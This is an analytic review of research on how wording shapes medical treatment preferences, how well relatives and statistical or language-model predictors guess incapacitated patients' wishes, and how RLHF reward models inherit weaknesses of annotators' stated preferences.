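Across eleven studies, positive descriptions were more persuasive than negative ones by only 0.07 of a standard deviation, and the one study that measured behaviour found a difference of 0.09. Sixteen studies compared how descriptions of gains and of losses affected behaviour, and found an average difference of 0.06. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. But the results varied a good deal between studies, so wording may matter in conditions that nobody has yet identified. In a more recent trial, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 students read positively or negatively worded summaries of research on treatments. On a scale from 3 to 30, their average readiness to use the treatments was 16.6 with positive wording and 17.1 with negative wording.

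These findings can be reconciled with the lung cancer experiment. Someone who reads about a single treatment may find it slightly more or less attractive depending on the wording, without changing her mind about having it. The lung cancer respondents had to choose between two treatments with opposite strengths, so a little extra attention to early deaths could reverse their choice. Because the patient in the two-treatment case is indifferent, even the slightest influence would decide her choice.

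The effect can also depend on who the patient is. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, physicians who chose treatments for people with haemophilia showed a typical framing effect, but those who chose for intravenous drug users showed none. A survey that finds no effect for one kind of patient therefore doesn't show that wording wouldn't affect the same doctors' choices for others.

### Relative and absolute risk

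Wording seems to matter most when it changes how large a benefit looks. In *Presenting Risk Information*, Edwards, Elwyn and colleagues (2001) reviewed several ways of presenting risks and found that the choice between relative and absolute figures had the largest effects. By contrast, messages about what people might lose by missing a screening test raised the odds of attendance by only 18%.

A drug that halves the risk of a stroke might cut it from 20 to 10 per cent, or from 0.0004 to 0.0002 per cent. Doctors would have to treat ten people to prevent one stroke in the first case, and 500,000 in the second. Patients, physicians and policy makers all tend to find the relative figure, a halved risk, more impressive than the absolute reduction.

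Someone can accept the drug when she hears that it halves her risk, then refuse it when she learns how small the risk was, without contradicting herself. The relative figure left out her risk without the drug, and she probably guessed that it was higher. Her first answer is poor evidence of how much the drug would benefit her, even if her reasoning was faultless. A survey can avoid this problem by stating the risk with and without the drug. This wouldn't help with the lung cancer question, because both versions already give all the figures.

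### Is it a mistake to respond to wording?

Tversky and Kahneman think it does. They use the term "invariance" for the principle that a person's preference should not depend on how the options are described. They regard it as so basic that decision theorists usually assume it without stating it as an axiom. Many theorists have given up the independence axiom because of the Allais choices, but giving up invariance would be much more damaging. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can't work if an outcome's utility changes when a researcher mentions deaths instead of survivors.

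In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer denies that rational people must always respond the same way to logically equivalent statements. Such statements can convey different things, because listeners also learn from which one the speaker chooses. Suppose that surgeons who favour an operation usually say that 90 patients in 100 survive it, and those with doubts usually say that 10 die. A patient who hears the first version has some evidence that her surgeon recommends the operation. If the surgeon knows more than she does, it makes sense for her to be influenced by this.

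This is a good defence of the patient, but it doesn't make her answer independent evidence. The surgeon asked about her preference to learn something about her, and if she inferred his opinion from his words, she may be repeating it to him. Like the doctor whose question pushed patients towards treatment B, he should give her agreement less weight than if he had given no hint.

The defence also doesn't explain every case. Physicians have less need than patients to guess at a colleague's advice about lung cancer, yet they were just as susceptible. A money experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is harder still to explain in this way. They asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time:

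| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gain $240 for certain | 25% chance of gaining $1,000 |
| Second choice | Lose $750 for certain | 75% chance of losing $1,000 |

Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices, and 73 per cent took the safe option in the first and the gamble in the second. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 per cent chose, gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When people were shown the combined options, everyone chose the better one. Nothing they might have inferred from the original wording could make it sensible to end up $10 worse off, so at least some framing effects are mistakes by the chooser's own standards.

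### Did people misread the lung cancer figures?

Macchi and Zulato propose a simpler explanation for the lung cancer results. In conversation, we expect each new statement to add something. A reader who learns that 10 patients die during surgery, 32 by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five may therefore add the numbers, although each includes the one before. She would get 108 deaths with surgery and 101 with radiation, when the correct totals are 66 and 78. This error is less likely with survival figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

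They tested the idea in three experiments in Italy. The first used the original running totals with 150 students, a third of them in medicine and a third in statistics. The second, with 180 students, compared running totals with a version that gave the new deaths in each period, such as "22 more" by the end of the first year. The third, with 430 people recruited online, used only mortality figures and added a version that stated how many patients died in each interval.

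| Experiment | How the figures were given | Chose surgery, survival wording | Chose surgery, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Running totals | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| Second | Running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Second | New deaths in each period | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Third | Running totals | Not tested | 17.0% |
| Third | New deaths in each period | Not tested | 68.5% |
| Third | Deaths in each interval | Not tested | 59.1% |

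The framing effect in the second experiment almost vanished when the numbers were clearer. In the third, 52 per cent of the people who read running totals thought the figures were wrong, compared with about 11 per cent in each of the other groups. One student in the first experiment complained that the deaths came to 108 out of 100. Some people's reasons rested on a factual mistake, like Gertrude's about the poisoned wine. Of the 117 who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45 per cent said it had better long-term results, the opposite of what the figures show.

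Misreading clearly explains much of the Italian results, but it may not fully explain the original one. In 1982, 58 per cent of respondents still chose surgery after reading the mortality figures, compared with 20 per cent in the first Italian experiment, which suggests that far fewer of them had added up the totals. The comparison with clearer figures also had only 45 people for each wording. Its gap of about 2 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the original 17 points.

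Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*, found a framing effect in both age groups even when she gave the numbers for separate intervals, which can't be misread in this way. Macchi and Zulato themselves call misreading only one possible interpretation, since people may choose for one reason and think of a better one afterwards.

### Do hypothetical answers predict real choices?

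Almost everyone in these experiments chose a treatment for an illness they didn't have. A real patient has more reason to study the figures and can ask her surgeon what they mean, but she may also be frightened and in pain. The economist Anthony Scott complained in 1965 that if you ask a hypothetical question, you get a hypothetical answer. Researchers can test this by comparing what people say they would do with what they do when the choice is real.

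The framing studies offer only limited help. The average effects on behaviour in Cochrane's review are close to zero, but only one of its studies measured whether positive or negative descriptions changed what people did. Most of the evidence on behaviour concerns messages about gains and losses. It can show whether such messages change habits or attendance at screening, but not whether a person who says she would choose surgery would later have it.

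Economists have compared real choices with survey answers more directly outside medicine, and they often find the same oddities in both. In 1984 Knetsch and Sinden gave people tickets for a prize draw. Half of the participants had to pay $2 to keep their ticket and the others could sell theirs for $2, so both groups were choosing between a ticket and $2. Although the money was real, only half of the first group kept their tickets, compared with 76 per cent of the second. A later analysis of more than 200 comparisons found that people typically demanded 2.6 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. This ratio did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical choices, though a more recent analysis had less clear results.

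The form of a question also changes the answer. People in one survey valued better river flows in the Grand Canyon at $91 on average when they answered yes or no to a stated price, but at $32 when they named their own figure. When other researchers asked for actual donations towards wind power, the average was $86 with a yes-or-no question and $36 when people picked an amount from a list.

These results make surveys look better as predictions but worse as measures of benefit. If the same quirks affect stated and actual choices, what people say may be a fair guide to what they will do, but a survey could predict patients' decisions perfectly without showing what was good for them. Framing also affects real patients, because a surgeon has to describe the operation somehow, so a researcher who compared survey answers with the operations patients chose would need to know what their surgeons had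 told them.

### What happens when people see both wordings

Even when people see both survival and mortality figures, their choice of treatment may depend on how many dates the figures cover. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, tested this format with lung cancer data, presented as the results of two treatments for an unnamed serious condition. When patients saw both kinds of figures for one month, one year and five years, they preferred the option that people usually choose when they see only mortality figures. When the researchers gave figures for six dates, both patients and physicians preferred the option that people usually choose after reading survival figures.

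In other experiments, people shown both survival and mortality figures responded from the start more like those shown only survival figures. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, both of these groups were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for a choice between a more effective treatment and a less toxic one. Negative wording made the more effective treatment less attractive than positive or mixed wording did.

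Showing both versions is still fairer than showing one, because the patient can see that they describe the same outcomes and the doctor doesn't hint at an answer by choosing one. But it doesn't reliably produce an answer halfway between those the two versions produce separately, and the results vary between studies. Some patients, like Joe in the cafeteria, may have no settled preference between early and late survival, so a better question wouldn't reveal one.

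### Asking for reasons, and teaching statistics

Several researchers have tried to make people think harder before they answer. Woodhead describes an experiment by Miller and Fagley in which people had to give a reason before choosing between programmes like those in the disease problem. This removed the framing effect. Sieck and Yates got the same result with the disease problem but not with a problem about scholarships. Warning people that they would have to explain their choices afterwards didn't remove the effect in either case.

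In an earlier lung cancer experiment, wording had no effect when students considered the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Woodhead gave younger and older adults a questionnaire designed to counteract framing. It worked for the younger group, but the older adults who completed it still showed a framing effect, whether the figures were given as running totals or for separate intervals. This is a serious limitation, since lung cancer mostly affects older people. Older adults who had received or provided care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less susceptible to wording, so familiarity with illness may help more than a questionnaire.

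Training has also had mixed results. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that lessons on sampling made students in Argentina less likely to be misled by how a problem presented sample sizes, but only partly helped qualified doctors in training. Before the lessons, the students were cautious about gains and took risks over losses, as people usually do. After studying probability, they did the reverse. An ideal remedy would have made their choices the same under both wordings.

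### Patient decision aids

Patient decision aids combine several of these methods. They are leaflets, videos or computer programs that describe the options, give the chances of benefit and harm, and help a patient work out which outcomes matter most to her. A good one can state absolute risks, show survival and mortality side by side, and avoid running totals that readers might add up.

Designers still have to decide what to include. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes an experiment on the choice between hormonal therapy alone and hormonal therapy with chemotherapy. People whose chart showed only how many patients survived were less likely to prefer the combined treatment than people whose chart also showed how many died and from what causes. Both charts were accurate, so a designer can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

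How an aid introduces the decision also affects what people choose. Women who made a hypothetical choice about a real cancer trial were less likely to choose standard treatment when the researchers presented the trial as an opportunity, whether the women would have to opt in or opt out. Presenting standard treatment and the trial as two options avoided this bias.

Trials of decision aids can test whether patients understand their options better and whether they choose the treatment that best fits what they say they value. The second test compares one stated preference with another, and a patient's choice can match her stated values even if she is wrong about what life after surgery will be like. To find out whether she benefited from her choice, researchers would have to follow her for years and estimate how her life would have gone with the treatment she turned down.

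## How well do people and predictive models choose for others?

Some patients are unconscious or too confused to answer even a clear question. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to act as their proxy and choose for them. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make their own treatment decisions when an important one was due.

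### Two standards for proxies

Medical ethics has two standards for proxies. Substituted judgement requires a proxy to choose what the patient would choose if she could. The best-interests standard requires the proxy to choose whatever would benefit her most, judging by what a reasonable person would prefer in her position.

Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order of standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. A proxy should first follow any instructions the patient gave in advance, ideally in a written advance directive. If she left none, he should use her values, past choices and statements to work out what she would have wanted. He should turn to her best interests only if she was never able to decide for herself or nobody knows anything relevant about her.

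*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two claims that substituted judgement combines. The first is a factual claim about what the patient would have decided, and the second is a moral claim that her proxy ought to decide the same way. A proxy can be sure what the patient would have decided and still doubt that they ought to follow it.

Suppose a woman has a serious infection that intravenous antibiotics would probably cure. She enjoys her life and has plans for next year, but she has a phobia of needles and has always refused injections. She is now unconscious, and her husband is almost certain that she would refuse the drip if she could speak. If he makes the choice she would make, rather than the one that is best for her, she will probably die.

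In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) discuss a patient with this fear and think the doctors should treat her. But they regard this as substituted judgement, properly understood, because they think a proxy should follow a patient's deeper values and not a decision she would make out of panic or weakness of will. Those values are close to the idealised preference that Otsuka uses to measure benefit, except that they may include things other than the patient's own good.

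On that reading, the two standards agree about the woman with the infection. They would conflict if she were ninety and had calmly told her husband for years that she wanted no more treatment. A reasonable person might still want the antibiotics, but her refusal would express her values. She refuses the drip in both cases, so her husband needs to know why.

### How often relatives are right

To test how well proxies predict a patient's choices, researchers usually describe an imaginary illness to a patient and a relative. They ask both which treatment the patient would want, and count how often the answers match. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The relatives were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had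 chosen them as her proxy, or if the two had already discussed her wishes.

It is better to compare the 68 per cent figure with the accuracy of someone who knows nothing about the patient and always gives the most common answer than with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, because patients' answers to yes-or-no questions are not evenly divided. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison possible. It analysed Swiss survey answers from 667 people aged 50 or over whose partners had also taken part. Everyone answered three questions about treatment, first for themselves and then for their partner.

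| Situation | Most common answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Their heart or breathing stops, in their present state of health | Attempt resuscitation | 63.3% |
| An accident, stroke or heart attack leaves them unable to decide, and doctors think recovery of that ability unlikely | Forgo all life-prolonging treatment | 94.6% |
| A disease causes unbearable pain or other symptoms | Accept reduced awareness | 59.1% |

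Someone who always gave the most common answer would get about 2.2 of the three questions right on average (0.633 + 0.946 + 0.591), while the partners averaged 1.9. The comparison is a little unfair to the partners, because they could also answer "don't know", which earned no point. Still, decades of living together seem to have given them little advantage over someone who knew only the most common answers.

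*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the stronger claim that proxies are no more reliable than chance. This understates their accuracy, whether chance means flipping a coin or guessing "yes" at random as often as patients say it, which would be right about 54 per cent of the time on the resuscitation question (0.633² + 0.367²). The claim is closer to the truth if proxies are compared with always guessing the most common answer.

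Meier and colleagues also asked people how important eleven things, such as being free of pain or not dying alone, would be to their partner in the last months of life. On average, people gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of the eleven. They correctly judged whether the item was important or unimportant to their partner for 8.6. More than 80 per cent believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. More confident people were more accurate, but the group as a whole was overconfident, which may explain why couples don't discuss the subject more.

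Meier and colleagues note that relatives often assume the patient wants what they would want themselves, and this explains many of the mistakes. Meier and colleagues also cite evidence that relatives predict patients' wishes more accurately than doctors do, so a hospital would not solve the problem by leaving the family out.

### Patients' own answers change

A proxy cannot reliably match a patient's answer if the patient would answer differently when asked again. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises a review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care are stable, but that about 30 per cent change unpredictably.

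How much patients' changing answers limit the accuracy of predictions depends on why the answers change. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients give a different answer when a researcher repeats a yes-or-no question a year later. If those patients have changed their minds, a relative who relies on remembering every original answer will predict only 70 per cent of the new answers correctly, but a relative who has kept up with the changes could predict them all.

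But perhaps nobody has changed her mind, and the answers merely vary from day to day around a settled view. If each answer matches that view with probability q, independently of the other, the two answers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This equals 0.70 when q is about 0.82. A relative who knew every patient's settled view would then match what the patient said on a particular day 82 per cent of the time, and nobody could do better without predicting patients' moods. 68 per cent looks less bad against that limit. But the limit can't fully explain the Swiss couples' errors, because they answered in the same survey, which rules out changes of mind over the years.

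A real change of mind also raises the moral question of which preference a proxy should follow. A healthy woman may say that she would rather die than be bedridden, then adapt if it happens, as many patients do. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes what a patient now prefers for a future condition from what the patient will prefer once in it. A proxy can report the current preference accurately and still be wrong about the later one.

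### Taking risks for someone else

A husband might refuse a dangerous operation on his wife's behalf even if he knows she would accept it. Psychologists have found that whether people take the same risks for others as for themselves depends on what is at stake.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, recruited 110 people in pairs of friends. Each chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a chance of winning £100, once for themselves, once for the friend and once for a stranger. One choice in each set affected what the recipient was paid. Batteux and colleagues summarised each person's caution with a number h, using a standard formula for the value of a chance of winning V:

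value = V ÷ (1 + hθ),

where θ is the odds against winning. For an even chance θ is 1. Someone with an h of 1 then values an even chance of £100 at £50, its average payoff, while someone with an h of 2 values it at about £33.

For the 99 people in the final analysis, the average logarithm of h was 0.60 when they chose for themselves, 0.55 for a friend and 0.36 for a stranger, where zero is neutral about risk and higher values mean more caution. So people were less cautious with a stranger's money than with their own, and treated a friend's much like their own. The ten participants who liked risk when choosing for themselves took fewer risks for the stranger. Batteux and colleagues suggest that we feel less fear or excitement about a gamble when somebody else will live with the result, so our choices follow the average payoff more closely.

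In medicine, people tend to be more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. The same researchers, in *Do we become more cautious for others…*, cite Polman and Wu's 2020 meta-analysis and one of their own for this finding. People are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else if it prevents a painful or deadly illness, and more likely to refuse one that could be fatal, even if their choice somewhat reduces the other person's quality of life. When little is at stake, the difference disappears.

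One explanation is that responsibility for a serious outcome makes people careful. If so, large sums of money should have the same effect. In a first experiment, 120 people made imaginary choices between a gamble and a sure sum equal to its average payoff, with amounts of up to £100 or up to £1 million. They gambled in 34 per cent of choices for a stranger and 29 per cent of choices for themselves, and the difference appeared only for gains, not losses. In a second experiment, 276 people made similar choices, a few of them for real bonuses, with amounts of up to £10 or up to £50. They again took more risks for others when choosing between gains. When gains and losses were combined, they took more risks for others only with the larger sums, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. But £50 is a small sum and the £1 million was imaginary, so the participants may not have felt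 responsible in the way that a patient's husband does.

The medical findings fit Bovens's suggestion that good people are more cautious with another person's welfare than with their own, but they don't show that this caution is right. They also mean that a proxy's choice is poor evidence of what he thinks the patient would choose. If a researcher asks a husband what he would do for his wife and he refuses the operation, he may wrongly think she would refuse it, or he may realize she would accept it but be unwilling to risk her life.

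Batteux and colleagues use a model by Tunney and Ziegler that distinguishes four perspectives a proxy might take. He might consider what is best for the other person, imagine what he would want in her place, try to simulate her own choice, or serve himself. The first and third correspond to the two standards in medical ethics. The second probably causes many wrong predictions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that participants mixed these perspectives. They believed that they should follow their partner's wishes, but they could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their apparent errors may have come from a different attitude to risk rather than ignorance of what their partner wanted.

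### Predicting preferences from data

If relatives do little better than guessing the most common answer, a computer might do as well by finding the most common answer among people who resemble the patient. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed this in 2014, calling it a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about imaginary medical situations and record their age, sex, education, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate how likely they were to want a treatment.

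Suppose 65 per cent of religious women over eighty would want resuscitation. The model would predict "yes" for every such woman and be right for 65 per cent of them. It can be more accurate only if it uses characteristics that divide people into groups whose members agree more.

According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use the result. It could inform a discussion between doctors and family, serve as a default that the proxy could reject, or serve as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's own values could override. The choice matters because a prediction that is right two times in three might help start a discussion but be a poor reason to overrule the proxy.

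Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. Developers would start with a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever it is given. They would then train it further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, medical records, interviews and answers to questions about imaginary treatments. Doctors could describe the patient's situation to the model and ask what she would want.

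### What the tests have found

Starke, Schopp and colleagues described the first working statistical predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues also analysed, and trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. The first model used basic demographic facts, the second used information that hospitals usually have, and the third used richer details of people's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the sample and tested them on the remaining fifth, so no model could score well by memorising the answers.

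Other researchers have tested language models on choices between treatments. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4, now an old model, some of a cancer patient's choices and asked it to predict others. The options differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team used choices between donor kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is instead about the moral choice of which patient should receive a kidney.

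| Test | What the model knew about each person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues, resuscitation | Demographic, medical or personal information | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer treatment | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, donor kidneys | 1, 3 or 5 earlier choices | 75.5%, 78.2% and 80.0% |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?*, small network fitted to each person | 20 earlier choices | 82.4% |

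All three of Starke and colleagues' models predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' partners did, even the model that used only demographic facts. But among Meier's couples, always answering "yes" to resuscitation would have been right 63.3 per cent of the time. If the figure was similar in the larger sample, the best model was only about seven percentage points more accurate than always answering "yes".

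The results for cancer and donor kidneys come from synthetic patients, whose choices Cheng and colleagues generated from statistical patterns in real patients' answers. For the kidneys, they gave each of 605 synthetic patients a fixed set of weights for the features of a kidney. These patients therefore had settled preferences, which some real people lack, and their answers didn't depend on whether the question mentioned deaths or survivors. GPT-4 inferred the kidney preferences fairly well from a few examples, but it was already 75.5 per cent accurate after seeing a single choice, so most of its success may have come from what the patients had in common. With cancer treatments, it was 53 per cent accurate after five examples, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent accurate after ten.

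*Who Gets the Kidney?* gives a reason to doubt that a language model is the right tool. Its language models improved little or not at all when given twenty of a person's earlier choices. A small neural network trained on the same twenty choices was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent in a version that allowed people to be undecided. The choices evidently contained enough information, which the language models failed to use. Training a language model further on one person's data, as Earp and colleagues propose, might work better than giving it examples, but this test didn't include that.

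Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study from Stanford and Google DeepMind in which language models used long interviews to imitate 1,052 people. They suggest that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the figure of about 85 per cent is the rate at which the models matched participants' answers, divided by the rate at which participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models would have matched only 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the relatives in Shalowitz and colleagues' review. So one can't compare the 85 per cent directly with the relatives' 68 per cent. The two figures also come from different questions, so this doesn't show that the models are no better than relatives.

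The National University of Singapore is developing a personalised predictor that learns from a person's responses to medical scenarios and shows which values led to each recommendation. On its project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the university reports that an early prototype agreed with participants in 86.7 per cent of cases. To find out whether the predictor is more accurate than participants' relatives, or than a simple rule that always picks the most popular treatment, the developers would have to test all three on the same cases.

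### Is a prediction the patient's own decision?

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction deserves less weight than an advance directive. A directive is better evidence because it records a preference the patient actually formed. They also borrow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's point that writing a directive is an act as well as a piece of evidence. A will works the same way. If a woman leaves her house to her niece, the niece owns it because of what the woman signed, even if someone could accurately predict that she would have preferred to leave it to her nephew.

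Proponents of predictors accept this ranking and want to use predictors only when there is no clear instruction. Earp and colleagues add that decades of campaigns have not persuaded most people to write directives, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made patients' care fit their goals better. Funer and Hempeler reply that digital tools could make planning easier, and researchers should put at least as much effort into this as into prediction.

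The two projects could be combined. Ballantyne and Style, two commentators whom Earp and colleagues answer, suggest letting a predictor draft a directive that the patient can correct while she is still well. Once she has read and approved it, the directive is her own decision. This seems the best answer to Buchanan and Brock's point, but it brings back the problem of wording, because a patient without a firm view may accept whatever the draft proposes.

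Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a more practical objection to personalised predictors. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like a friend's father after a stroke. Marchegiani would give the family the email instead. If no such evidence exists, the model can only rely on what people in general prefer, even though its prediction seems specific to the patient. Her argument is convincing when the evidence is one clear statement, but weaker when it consists of small hints in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. A model might combine those hints usefully, but nobody has yet shown that one can do this for medical choices.

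### Copying choices that the patient would regret

If a personalised model learns from records in which the woman who fears needles refused six injections, it will probably predict, correctly, that she would refuse a seventh. Earp and colleagues say that the model should be designed to reflect her values instead. But the tests described above compare predictions with people's answers, so a model that allowed for her fear and recommended the drip would be marked wrong.

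Developers face this difficulty as soon as they choose their training data. A post on a BMJ blog about an attempt to build a predictor for resuscitation lists some of the things it could predict: the instruction on the patient's file, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after talking it over. These can differ, and only the first is recorded in a database.

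No one can check the prediction against what the patient really wanted either. She can't answer while she is unconscious, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are about to lose that ability, and asking those patients again if they recover. Researchers could also ask people whether they would want a particular fear or habit to guide their doctors. The answers would give a model a target other than past behaviour, but they would still be stated preferences, with the usual weaknesses.

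Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictors for best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. A doctor who has to judge what a reasonable person would prefer has good reason to learn what people in the patient's position do prefer, even though critics object that statistics about other people are too impersonal to show respect for a patient's own will. For the woman with the infection, a model given only her age and illness would very likely recommend the antibiotics, because most people want to survive an infection, while the personalised model would repeat her refusal. For the ninety-year-old who had calmly decided against more treatment, the personalised model would be the better guide.

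## What AI systems learn from stated preferences

A patient preference predictor estimates what one person would choose. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems also collect people's choices, but they use them to train a system to behave as people prefer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns from their choices how to score outputs, and the system is trained to maximise that score. If people's choices are a poor guide to what benefits them, the score will be too.

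### How comparisons become a reward

A language model writes two replies, A and B, to the same question. An annotator, usually someone the developer pays to judge outputs, picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each reply a number, so that the numbers predict the annotators' choices. The standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed, is

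P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies and P is the probability that an annotator prefers A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A leads by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 2, it is 88 per cent.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.2. The formula then gives a 69 per cent chance that an annotator picks A. If she picks A, the training program widens the gap between the scores a little. If she picks B, it narrows the gap, and the adjustment is more than twice as large because the prediction was further off. The same internal settings determine every score, so each adjustment also affects the scores of replies that nobody has compared.

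The developer then trains the language model to write replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this step can greatly magnify a small difference. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.41. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model was equally likely to write A or B at first and β is 10, it will choose A over B 98 per cent of the time after training. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of comparison.

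Adding the same number to all reward scores changes nothing, as with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. But in a standard gamble, a difference is large if someone would take a large risk to get the better outcome, while in a reward model it is large if people nearly always choose the same way. They may agree only because the difference is easy to see. Almost everyone would prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, while half the annotators might miss an error in the dose of a drug. The reward model would then treat the spelling mistake as the more serious fault.

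The reward tracks benefit only if annotators have real preferences about the replies, based on an accurate idea of what would help the person who asked. They must also agree more often when more is at stake, and this pattern must hold for replies they have never seen. Annotators rarely judge replies to their own questions, so their position is much like a proxy's. They also tend to answer a narrower question than what would be good for the user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers typically ask how well a reply follows the user's instructions, or how harmful it is.

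### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotators' answers don't express preferences. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. Some had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others may work out a preference only when asked, and a different detail may catch their attention the next time.

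Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, for cases where one person had scored very similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20 per cent. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, so in the others people may have had good reasons for giving different scores. In 44 of the 65, the replies also came from the same model. In one of these cases, someone scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.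 They attributed four to confusion or careless reading and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

PluriHarms tested whether wording changed the scores, as it had changed people's choices between surgery and radiation. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 17 per cent of 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score for that request fell from 80 to 65 when it was reworded. For two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, only 5 per cent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

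Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors lean in one direction, so they would not cancel out over many annotators as random errors largely would. They measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a single theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of the same annotator's scores. Annotators who varied less than the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those who varied more. The abstract presents this gap between the two groups as the effect of removing the inconsistent annotators, but removing the more variable half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The measure is also questionable, because someone who sees a great difference between a minor breach of privacy and a serious one will vary more than someone who condemns both equally.

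They also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. To test this, they simulated panels of five people and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". In the detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. So the choice of annotators matters when panels are small, but nobody has an independent measure of harm to check whether the new verdicts are better.

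A new survey by the same researchers adds little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average scores shifted by 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants (about 13 per cent) changed a score by 15 points or more. This seems inconsistent with the 17.7-point shift, because two people could hardly move the averages that far.

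Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge many of their study's limits. A single researcher decided which PluriHarms requests were equivalent, and classifying the 44 PRISM cases required judgement. They examined only inconsistent answers in PRISM, so they can't estimate how common missing preferences are among the consistent ones. They also leave open whether filtering out annotators would produce a better reward model. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

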